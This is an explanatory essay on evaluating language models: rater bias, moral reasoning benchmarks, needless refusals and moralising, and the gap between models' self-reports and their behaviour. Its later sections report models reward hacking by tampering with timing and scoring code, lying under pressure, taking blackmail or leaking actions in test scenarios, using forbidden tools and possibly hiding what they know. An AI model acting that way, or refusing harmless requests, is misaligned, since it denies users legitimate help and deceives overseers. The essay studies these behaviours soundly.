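Paying attention to style can be sensible. In the example of the two labellers, authoritative texts were more often sound than plain ones, so a reader who couldn't check the facts did better by favouring them. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 18.6% of answers in technical language and 25.0% of those in simple words. The sample is too small to draw much from this difference, but it gives no reason to mark technical answers down.

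People aren't always swayed by the appearance of expertise. Earlier studies found that irrelevant neuroscience makes an explanation seem better, but in the classroom experiment reported in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), students gave their highest ratings to good explanations without the neuroscience.

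Rewarding a sign of quality can make it less reliable. If training makes a model sound assured in every answer, its tone no longer helps readers tell the right answers from the wrong ones. A rater who was right to rely on tone when judging the model's early answers could be misled by it after training. Developers would have to keep checking whether the more assured answers are still more often right.

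More time and expertise should make raters harder to mislead. The researchers who checked answers carefully reported far more errors than the crowd workers, and Hosking and colleagues recommend selecting and training a group of raters and giving them incentives to be accurate. Professional status alone is not enough, since Dr. Fox's first audience included people with medical degrees and doctorates, who were judging a field they didn't know and couldn't look anything up.

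But expert checking is expensive, and RLHF needs large numbers of comparisons. Developers could have experts check only a sample of answers, then use their verdicts to estimate how much the cheaper raters overvalue each style. A good sample would include many assertive answers, because the crowd workers' error counts differed most from the researchers' on those.

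## How models argue and moralise about right and wrong

An expert can look up whether aspirin is safe for a child with flu, but can't look up whether a daughter should tell her dying father about a family quarrel. Anyone who rates a model's advice on the second question has to judge the argument itself. Language models argue fluently about such cases, but their fluency doesn't show whether they have weighed the case or only written what people usually write about similar ones.

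Aristotle made a similar distinction about people in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book II, chapter 4). A person can write something grammatical without knowing grammar, by luck or because someone else told them what to write. A person can also do what a just person would do without doing it as a just person does. Aristotle says that to act as a just person does, they must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and settled character. He thought the knowledge counted for little without the other two. He said that people who take refuge in moral argument, expecting it to make them good, are like patients who listen carefully to the doctor and then ignore the advice.

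### Moral performance and moral competence

In a 2026 paper in Nature, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities applied a related distinction to language models, between moral performance and moral competence. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham's UAB Reporter (2026), which draws on co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, moral performance means producing morally appropriate answers, while moral competence means producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

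Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace the terms "competence" and "performance" to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know of their language from what they say on a particular occasion. When a person keeps giving good moral advice, we usually explain it by their understanding. That explanation is less secure for a model, which may have been trained on thousands of discussions of the same case. Acceptable moral answers alone therefore don't show whether a model reasoned about the case or reproduced familiar patterns, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

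Bayes' rule shows why familiar cases are poor tests. After a good answer,

$$\frac{P(\text{competent} \mid \text{good answer})}{P(\text{facsimile} \mid \text{good answer})} = \frac{P(\text{good answer} \mid \text{competent})}{P(\text{good answer} \mid \text{facsimile})} \times \frac{P(\text{competent})}{P(\text{facsimile})}$$

Suppose a competent model and a facsimile both answer the trolley problem well 95% of the time. A good answer then doesn't change the odds that a model is competent. If a competent model handles an unfamiliar case well 90% of the time and a facsimile does so 30% of the time, a good answer triples those odds. Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that models have not seen and will answer badly if they guess at the expected reply. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and family relationships too unusual to have a stock answer.

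They also say that models sometimes give opposite answers when a question changes from multiple choice to a brief open reply. Another difficulty is that a moral verdict can depend on many considerations at once, and cultures disagree about how to weigh them. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

Some philosophers reserve moral competence for beings that care about others and can bear responsibility. Freire and colleagues say current models lack competence in this strong sense. Experiments can address the narrower question of whether a model's verdicts follow the morally relevant facts.

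### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which sorts people's moral reasons into six stages. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz considers stealing a drug that could save his dying wife. Someone who says he shouldn't because he would go to prison is reasoning at Stage 1, where the concern is punishment. Stage 2 adds self-interest. Stages 3 and 4 appeal to other people's expectations and to rules. Stages 5 and 6 appeal to abstract principles, such as a right to life that outweighs property.

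The researchers gave 13 models the Heinz dilemma and five others: a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. They posed each dilemma in three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned each of the more than 600 answers to a stage.

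| Kohlberg stage | Models' answers | Typical human share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The two highest stages account for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% of people's. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. The average across models was 5.20 with direct questions, 5.48 with step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 with the moral philosopher persona, but these differences were not statistically significant. The persona could do little to raise the scores, because the scale stops at 6 and the models' answers already sounded like a philosopher's without it.

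Kasat and colleagues propose that the models show "moral ventriloquism", in which training on human preferences teaches them the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it. This explanation is plausible, since raters probably like answers that mention dignity and rights, but the experiment provides weaker evidence for it than for the description of how models talk.

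### Whether the high-stage language is hollow

Kasat and colleagues took the human column in the table from earlier literature, including the Moral Machine experiment, which collected people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. Those choices don't show what reasons people would have written down, and no people answered the same prompts as the models for the same judges.

The researchers also expected a model that genuinely reasons to develop as people do, with larger models reaching higher stages and most answers at Stage 4. But children start with punishment and rules because of how they grow up, whereas a model learns from text that includes constitutions, sermons and moral philosophy, so it could start with principles whether or not it understands them.

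The model judges may also favour such language. Their average scores were close, from 5.35 to 5.47, but they were all trained on human preferences and could share a bias. Kasat and colleagues didn't check the stages against human ratings. They acknowledge that Kohlberg's top stages resemble what preference training rewards, which makes their argument partly circular.

To answer this objection, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that presumably received less moral training. It used a sparser moral vocabulary, and they say its stage scores were also lower. But in their table it averages 5.33, above the 5.00 for Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would give much better evidence, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

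In Kasat and colleagues' study, the models' choices varied a great deal across the six dilemmas, although every model had a consistency score above 0.90. The models almost always chose to break the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise cases, almost always chose to follow it in the doctor's case, and were divided over Heinz and the lifeboat. Kasat and colleagues conclude that the answers follow from training, not from the problem. But similar stage scores do not show that models ignore the problem, because two answers can both belong to Stage 5 and recommend different things for different reasons.

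The best support for ventriloquism would be models whose reasons and choices don't match. Across all the models, the two were strongly associated, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Some models had larger mismatches, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, while DeepSeek R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had the smallest. These mismatches are hard to interpret because one of the paper's charts treats breaking a rule as the principled choice, whereas Kohlberg graded the reasons rather than the verdict. For example, a doctor who tells a patient the truth out of respect for her autonomy follows a rule for a high-stage reason.

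The paper also contains inconsistencies. In one figure, the models' divergence from the human baseline ranges from 0.20 to 0.76, but in another every model is above 0.60. The table assigns 10% of answers to Stage 4, but a chart shows Stage 4 answers from only two models, at about 11% each, which would come to less than 2% overall. According to the text, every model was highly consistent across dilemmas, yet another chart singles out DeepSeek-V3.1 for low consistency. These problems make the finer comparisons between models unreliable, but they don't threaten the finding that models overwhelmingly use the language of principle.

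### Moral concepts inside a model

Researchers can also look for moral concepts in a model's internal state. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this with 14 models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used a theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged the model's internal state over short scenarios about it and subtracted the average over other scenarios:

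$$v_{\text{care}} = \text{average state}_{\text{care}} - \text{average state}_{\text{other}}$$

The result is a direction in the model's internal space. To check it, the researchers gave the model Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, without showing it the labels. The internal states for posts labelled with a concern tended to lie further along the matching direction. The researchers then added a multiple of the direction to the internal state while the model was answering, and its moral judgements shifted as predicted.

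Base models already made these moral distinctions, and later training changed them selectively. Preference training therefore can't be the only source of a model's moral language, and the model does more than repeat stock phrases. But a model would need to tell cruelty from disloyalty just to predict novels and court reports. It can have these concepts and still use them badly, or use them only to make an answer sound right.

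### Readers' ratings and philosophers' checklists

People often think highly of models' moral advice. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with that of The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. American participants rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the columnist's.

Readers of a moral argument can check more than Dr. Fox's audience could, because they can follow its steps and notice whether it overlooks someone who would be hurt. Still, high ratings don't make the advice right, and one good reply to each letter can't show how the model would respond if the facts changed. May objects that researchers have based claims of moral expertise on such ratings without testing competence.

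Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, defend the models with different evidence. They reanalysed MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of points a good analysis should cover. Frontier models' ordinary answers had covered about 60% to 75% of the checklists, which looked disappointing. Zhu and Lazar objected that the philosophers had listed considerations while the models had written answers, and a good answer leaves some considerations out. So they asked the models to write checklists too.

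| Model | Philosophers' points covered by its checklist | Score of its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

These results come from 100 of the cases. They are good evidence that the models know most of the considerations philosophers raise, but also that this knowledge does little to separate strong models from weak ones. A model with 8 billion parameters covered more of the philosophers' considerations than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored 18 points lower. Zhu and Lazar read the small models' scores as a sign that even small models have substantial moral knowledge. The scores may also mean that the test is easy, since a general entry in a model's list, such as the interests of everyone affected, can match many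 of a philosopher's considerations.

However, a comparison of 11 models on 100 cases chosen to favour the human side found 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's checklist and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. The human checklists also caused some of the models' low scores. By MoReBench's own rules, 44% of those checklists were too specific, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

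This makes the pessimistic reading of MoReBench look wrong, or at least exaggerated. But listing considerations tests something close to the first of Aristotle's conditions, the one he thought counted least. It is weaker evidence that a model weighs them correctly, which Zhu and Lazar also regard as the more advanced skill. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* goes further and suggests that today's systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, though it bases this on experience using the best models rather than on measurement.

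### Unrequested lectures and needless refusals

Models give moral arguments to people who want them, such as someone asking for advice on a dilemma, but also to people who don't. A novelist who asks for a villain's speech may also get a paragraph on the importance of kindness. Moralising here means such unrequested lecturing and refusals of harmless requests on moral or safety grounds.

Refusals are easier to count than lectures. XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, has 250 safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 requests that a model should refuse. Meta's Llama 2, an unusually cautious model, fully refused 38% of the safe requests. Its developers had taught it to avoid helping with violence, and it seems to have responded partly to the word "kill", a surface marker in the question.

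That figure is too old to describe current assistants. OR-Bench (2025) extended the method to 80,000 automatically written prompts and compared 32 models. Those that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. This suggests that many developers had made their models more likely to refuse in general, without making them much better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Not every needless refusal is moralising, however, since those that Muhamed and colleagues counted were objections to missing or faulty information.

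A low rate of needless refusal can still affect many users, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It refuses 95 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones, so about 84% of its refusals are mistakes. A developer who looked only at the harmful requests would find the model right 95% of the time.

Lecturing may make a model seem good. Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, found that people who condemn wrongdoing come across as more moral. Condemning a behaviour was even more convincing than saying outright that one doesn't do it. Participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who falsely claimed to behave well, but did not think badly of hypocrites who admitted doing what they condemned. The researchers concluded that people treat condemnation as information about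 the speaker's own behaviour and resent it when that information is false.

Jordan and colleagues studied people, but readers may judge chatbots in the same way. If a model warns against dishonesty when asked to help with a sales letter, a reader may conclude that the model is honest. This inference has some basis among people, since someone who condemns lying risks embarrassment if caught in a lie. But a developer can train a model to condemn lying in every conversation without making the model's own statements any more truthful.

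The person whose request the model refused is likely to be less impressed. Hosking and colleagues' raters marked such refusals down heavily, so ordinary preference ratings should discourage them, and models probably learn to refuse more from separate safety training. A short moral comment after a helpful answer inconveniences the user little, and preference ratings and safety training may both leave it uncorrected.

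### Changing a detail that matters

One general way to separate competence from rhetoric is to keep the wording similar and change what matters morally, as XSTest's pairs do. Haas and colleagues want evaluations to vary both relevant and irrelevant details in the same scenario. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

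One simple way to score such a test is

$$\text{score} = |p_{\text{relevant}} - p_{\text{original}}| - |p_{\text{irrelevant}} - p_{\text{original}}|$$

where each $p$ is how often the model condemns the lie. Suppose a model condemns the original lie in 90% of its answers, the surprise-party lie in 10%, and the Tuesday lie in 88%. It scores $0.80 - 0.02 = 0.78$. Another model condemns them in 90%, 85% and 60% of its answers and scores $0.05 - 0.30 = -0.25$, however thoughtful each answer sounds. The surprise party is itself a stock example, so a real test would need exceptions that are hard to find in the training text. It would also need changes that most people agree should alter the verdict.

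Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, found that existing evaluations of models' moral reasoning pay too much attention to verdicts and too little to the quality of the reasoning. Many also give the model a short scenario in which nearly every detail matters. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, compared models with people on these standard scenarios and on ones that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Leading models generally did better than people without expert training on the standard scenarios, but several did significantly worse than people when they had to find the relevant facts themselves. The researchers conclude that current evaluations may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning.

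Irrelevant details can sway models' moral judgements, which is a more serious problem than their tendency to appeal to principles. Letters to advice columns often mention things like the weather, an old grievance or the name of the restaurant, and a good columnist knows which to ignore. Zhu and Lazar, who are otherwise optimistic, cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with a fairly clear answer.

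Wording alone can have a large effect on a model's moral decisions. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine frontier models in simulated jobs and worded each dilemma five ways without changing the facts. They also raised the stakes in five steps, for example from a small chemical leak to one that threatened a school. A model may reasonably change its decision once as the stakes rise, but it shouldn't switch back and forth, and rewording shouldn't change its decision at all. In the worst of many comparisons, rewording changed how often a model took a given action by 99 percentage points. The models were acting as agents, so this doesn't show how much their advice to a person would vary. A decision that depends so heavily on wording can't come from anything like the settled character in Aristotle's third condition.

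### Challenging one step of an argument

If a model has only copied the form of a moral argument, it may have trouble when someone questions one of the steps. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) based a test on this idea in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no clearly right answer and let each model reach its own verdicts. A judge model identified the kind of argument behind each verdict, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule, and asked the standard critical questions for that kind.

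Suppose a model advises someone to reveal a friend's secret because the friend may be in danger. This is an argument from consequences, so the judge's questions might cover how likely the danger is and whether revealing the secret could cause other harm. Two judge models then scored whether the model's replies were believable, were relevant to the conclusion, and gave enough reason to accept it. A model could score well whichever verdict it gave.

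The models' defences scored well above the minimum on every measure, which is evidence against the idea that they can only recite an opening statement. The most common weakness was giving too little support for the conclusion. Weak defences were about as long as the others but contained more hedges, so hedging was some indication of a weaker argument in this setting.

Henselmans and colleagues also compared the reasoning a model wrote before its verdict with the justification it then gave the user. For every model they could compare, the two used different kinds of argument in at least 20% of the dilemmas, and the models defended the earlier reasoning better. A user who reads only the final answer may therefore see different and weaker arguments than those in the reasoning. This need not be deceptive, since a person may decide by weighing consequences and then explain the decision by citing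 a promise. For two of the models, the developers released only summaries of the reasoning, which can misrepresent it.

A model could also score well because it is good at debating. A lawyer can answer every objection to a position she was assigned, whether or not she believes it, and Henselmans and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models are more persuasive than expert human debaters. Both judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the models tested, although the researchers reviewed the judges' disagreements by hand.

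A stricter test would combine the two methods by changing the fact that the challenged step depends on. If the model's answer is to reveal the secret because the friend is in danger, the tester can start again with the friend safe and everything else the same. If the answer is still to reveal it, with an equally fluent new reason, the first answer probably didn't depend on the danger.

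## What models say they value and what they do

A language model can argue well for keeping a friend's secret and then reveal one while managing somebody's email. Developers would like to rely on what models say about themselves, because asking a model how it would behave takes much less work than watching it do thousands of tasks, and some situations are too rare or dangerous to test. But people's statements about themselves are a poor guide to their behavior, as Schwitzgebel and Rust found with professors.

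### Comparing answers with behaviour

Researchers test how accurately a model describes itself by asking what it values or would do, observing it in matching situations, and comparing its answers with its behavior. For example, they might ask how often it would abandon a correct answer if the user insisted on a wrong one. They would then ask it a few hundred questions, object each time it answers correctly, and count how often it gives in.

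A model can be wrong about how often it gives way and in which situations. It might claim never to give way but do so 30% of the time, or predict that it will give way on law but mostly do so on chemistry. Researchers can check predictions about when a model will give way by correlating them with its behaviour across situations. They can also test whether models that call themselves cautious are more cautious than other models.

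Answers and behaviour can agree for a bad reason if researchers measure both with questionnaires. A researcher might ask a model whether it agrees with "I tend to tell the truth even when it is awkward", then describe an awkward situation and offer four possible responses. Some models tend to agree with any statement, or to choose whatever sounds best, and such a habit raises both scores. In the simplest case,

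$$\text{self-report} = D + H \qquad \text{scenario score} = B + H$$

where $D$ is how the model would describe itself without the habit, $B$ is how it really tends to behave, and $H$ is the effect of the habit. If the three vary independently and by equal amounts across models, the correlation between the two scores is

$$\frac{\text{variance of } H}{\text{variance of } D + \text{variance of } H} = \frac{1}{2}$$

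although the descriptions have nothing to do with the behaviour. Researchers can avoid this by observing behaviour in another form, such as ordinary conversation, and having people rate it.

### Twenty-five models describe themselves

Earlier researchers had given models personality tests designed for people, so their poor results might only have shown that human traits describe models badly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) instead wrote 300 items, mostly about chatbot habits such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, in separate conversations. The answers were very stable and grouped into five traits.

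Contreras then sent the models 20 ordinary user requests and collected 2,500 responses. Three language models rated all the responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across models.

| Trait | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and model judges | People's ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
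| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The noise in people's ratings was too small to explain an average correlation of 0.09. Contreras estimates that correlations between 0.55 and 0.78 were possible despite the noise, depending on the trait. People and model judges agreed most about guardedness, which covers caution and refusals, but the models' own reports did not predict how guarded they were rated. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it well above average.

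Verbosity is a partial exception. With only 25 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity was also nearly unrelated to how many words a model wrote (correlation 0.12), and may instead reflect a tendency to add unrequested offers and disclaimers.

Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness, meaning how well they adapt to and engage with the user, had a correlation of 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same models. The agreement with the model judges may be false, since the judges and the models they rated may have learned the same picture of how a good assistant sounds. The difference remained after correcting for length and formatting, but it rests on one test that only just reached significance, and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

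Question format can also create false disagreement. When Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios, the two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models. A model may also adopt a persona for surveys that it drops in conversation, in which case the gap is weaker evidence about self-description in general. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studies how question format changes the measured gap.

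*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) derives each scenario from a questionnaire statement, which addresses another possible objection, that the situations didn't match the statements closely enough. Self-reports from 25 models still predicted behaviour poorly, and often didn't even rank the models correctly on a trait.

### Whose behaviour the answers describe

When a model does predict its behaviour, it may be drawing on what it knows about AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, separated this general knowledge from self-knowledge. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving way to users, lying under pressure, demographic bias and misuse of tools. Within each evaluation, they measured how often a model showed the behaviour in each of several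 situations, then correlated those rates with predictions.

The researchers varied how much information the predictor received and whom the question was about.

| Information given | Who answers, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
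| The model's record in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself | 0.35 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself didn't. A question about AI agents in general did about as well as one about the model, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also made better use of another model's record than that model did.

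The 0.35 is less striking than it looks because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors, while the 0.24 comes from one model's answers at a time. In a better comparison, Blandfort and Pawar found that models' answers had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

Suppose a driver predicts that he will speed when he is late for a flight. He could know this about himself, or he could know only that people speed when they are late. If his predictions fit his neighbours' driving just as well as they fit his own, he is probably relying on what he knows about drivers in general.

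The models could have had nothing individual to report, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to a model:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{others}}}{r_{\text{max}}}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{others}}$ is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and $r_{\text{max}}$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If these were 0.6 and 0.9, the share would be 0.56. For accuracy on school and university subjects, the share was only about 0.04, because models score poorly on the same subjects. The share was much higher when models played an airline agent whose simulated customer kept demanding something the company's rules forbade. The airline test is also harder to predict, since a model sees only the start of the conversation.

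The demographic bias test avoids both problems. Much of the variation was specific to each model, and each model was given all the information that determined its decision about a loan or a job. Its predictions about itself and about AI agents in general were equally accurate, each with a correlation of 0.26. The models may still have a little self-knowledge, because their predictions added slightly to what other models' behaviour could explain. But that extra information could also come from reading the questions well.

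We would expect a model to learn a general picture of AI behaviour, because its training text includes many descriptions of AI assistants but hardly any of how this particular model will behave after training. Ordinary training also doesn't reward a model for predicting its own habits. Larger models were no better at predicting their own habits in these tests, although the data don't rule out a small improvement.

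Asking a model about itself changed its answers in one way, by making its predictions more favourable. Models put their own rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general when given only a description, and 9 points below when shown the exact questions. On the knowledge test, naming the model raised the predicted score.

### Habits with little to hide

Flattery matters less when the behaviour is a working habit, such as when to ask the user a question. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) profiled 18 models on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user, repeating each task three times. They recorded 23 habits, including when a model searches the web, how it handles missing information and whether it suggests next steps. For each habit, they then asked 14 of the models to choose the option that best described their typical behaviour.

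A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the habits, whereas random choices would match on 33.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 34.8% and GPT-5.6 Terra on 69.6%. A bias towards flattering answers can't easily explain so many mistakes about things like the timing of a web search, although a few of the options are less flattering than others, such as leaving an assumption unstated, which looks careless.

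Even the gain over random choices may not show self-knowledge. Song and colleagues didn't test how well a model would score by naming the behaviour most common among AI agents. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that such answers could score about as well as the models' actual answers.

### What models prefer and how well they work

Other researchers infer a model's values from its choices. They repeatedly ask the model which of two outcomes it prefers, then rank the outcomes from its answers. These rankings can be consistent and disturbing, as when a model values the lives of some nationalities above others. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether these preferences influence a model's work.

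Researchers asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Judge models compared the entries without seeing the promised outcome.

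Entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of comparisons, which is not reliably different from chance. The models could vary the quality of their work, since entries written with a direct appeal to do well won 76.8% of comparisons against entries written from the same prompt without it. Entries from prompts that called the model "world-class" won 61.2% against those from prompts that called it "skilled". The appeal also made entries longer and their vocabulary rarer, so the judges' stylistic preferences may explain some of its effect.

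This lack of effect isn't necessarily a fault, since a good translator works just as well when the prize money will go to her second-favourite charity. The models did respond to some consequences. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no named sponsor. So a value that training has probably reinforced strongly, such as avoiding harm, can affect the work even though a preference between countries doesn't.

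The setting can also change how much weight a model gives a value. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from direct questions and from strategic games. Every model's estimated weight on the environment was large in the direct questions but much smaller in the games. The weight on the other player's payoff also shrank, while the weight on inequality was close to zero in both settings.

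### Where stated preferences predict behaviour

A model's stated preferences can predict its advice very well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose between two donation recipients at a time from a list of 72. In separate conversations, they asked each model which of two recipients a user should give to. The two sets of rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

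The models were also more likely to refuse to recommend a donation when they ranked the recipients low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Three of the models cited a need to stay neutral in 27% to 30% of refusals involving their least-preferred recipients, but in only 1% to 2% of those involving their most-preferred ones. Their appeals to neutrality therefore partly reflected how low they ranked the recipients.

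The link was much weaker when the recipient had nothing to do with the task. Slama and colleagues told the models that a user would win money for a recipient by correctly answering questions about a short passage. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear relation. Preferences had no detectable effect on longer tasks that required tools.

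Which charity a model prefers and which one a user should support are nearly the same question, so a model can be consistent by giving nearly the same answer to both. The prompt also described the choice as subjective, which may have led the model to give its own opinion. The result still matters because users who ask for advice receive the model's preferences, even if those preferences affect nothing else the model does.

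Slama and colleagues describe a broader case from Chiu and colleagues (2025), who inferred how models rank values such as truthfulness and care from their choices in dilemmas. In a comparison between models, those rankings helped predict which would do badly on HarmBench, a separate safety benchmark. Because the rankings came from choices rather than self-descriptions, the result supports using one kind of behaviour to predict another more than it supports trusting what a model says about itself.

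Blandfort and Pawar also object that studies reporting a link between statements and behaviour didn't include a comparison forecast made without consulting the model. If most assistants favour the same charities, another model's ranking might also predict the donation advice. The prediction would still be just as useful to someone choosing a model, but it wouldn't show that the model has self-knowledge.

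### Cheating, lying and blackmail

Misjudging a web search does little harm, but developers also want to know whether a model will cheat when cheating is rewarded. METR, which tests how well AI models work on their own, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks. For example, some tasks give a higher score for faster programs, and o3 found ways to tamper with the timing or copy the answer that the scoring program had already worked out.

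Models could explain why cheating is wrong and claimed they would never do it. METR showed o3 one of its own cheating plans and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. But on some other tasks, o3 consistently maintained that its actions were acceptable.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of tasks. It was over 43 times as common on a harder set of research tasks, perhaps because the model could read the scoring code, and it occurred in every run on one of them. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve one of the tasks in the intended way, made almost no difference. The model still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said that the work would help scientists and had real consequences.

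METR acknowledges that a model might treat an artificial test as a game in which finding loopholes is allowed. The human experts who did METR's tasks could earn more by scoring higher, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. Some cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late. These results are for a model from 2025, and the rate for current models may be different.

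Blandfort and Pawar compared more recent models' predictions about themselves with what the models did. To test lying, they used statements that a model accepted as true when asked neutrally, then pressured it to assert the opposite. When a model was shown the exact test material, its predictions about its own lying had a correlation of 0.20 with where it lied. The other models' actual rates of lying had a correlation of 0.73 with where it lied. Models seem to lie in much the same cases under pressure, but they don't predict those cases well when asked about themselves.

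Blandfort and Pawar also reran scenarios that Anthropic published in 2025, in which a model working for an organisation could blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die. The scenarios differed in the model's goal and in whether something threatened it. Blandfort and Pawar ran each of 24 versions 20 times per model. The models had the full instructions and emails when they predicted their own conduct, and they almost always put their chance of doing harm at 0%.

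That was accurate for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, which never took the harmful action. Llama 3.3, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and four others sometimes took it after giving the same kind of assurance, so "I would never do that" was useless for telling the safer models from the others. Even the results for the three models that never took the action may overstate their safety, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

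### Hypocrisy, lack of self-knowledge and change of setting

A model that promises not to cheat and then cheats may have known it was likely to cheat and denied it, or it may have had no way to predict what it would do. It may also reliably avoid cheating in conversation but not in programming tasks, so its promise holds only in conversation.

To estimate how many people have done something embarrassing, survey researchers can ask participants how many items on a list they have done, without asking which ones. Only half the participants get a list that includes the embarrassing item, and none of them has to admit to it directly. If the average count is 2.0 without the item and 2.3 with it, about 30% have done it. Blandfort and Pawar used this technique with six of their models on four evaluations. The correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour was 0.00. If the models were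 hiding accurate knowledge of themselves, the technique didn't reveal it.

But some of the models' denials do look like concealment. One evaluation offers a model a forbidden tool while the pressure to use it increases. When asked directly how often they would use it, models almost always said they wouldn't, and their answers didn't predict the situations in which they did. When they had to choose which of two situations was more likely to tempt them, the correlation between their answers and their behavior rose to 0.21. It was 0.26 when the questions were about AI agents in general. The models apparently had some information about which situations tempt AI agents and left it out when answering about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar say their tests can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

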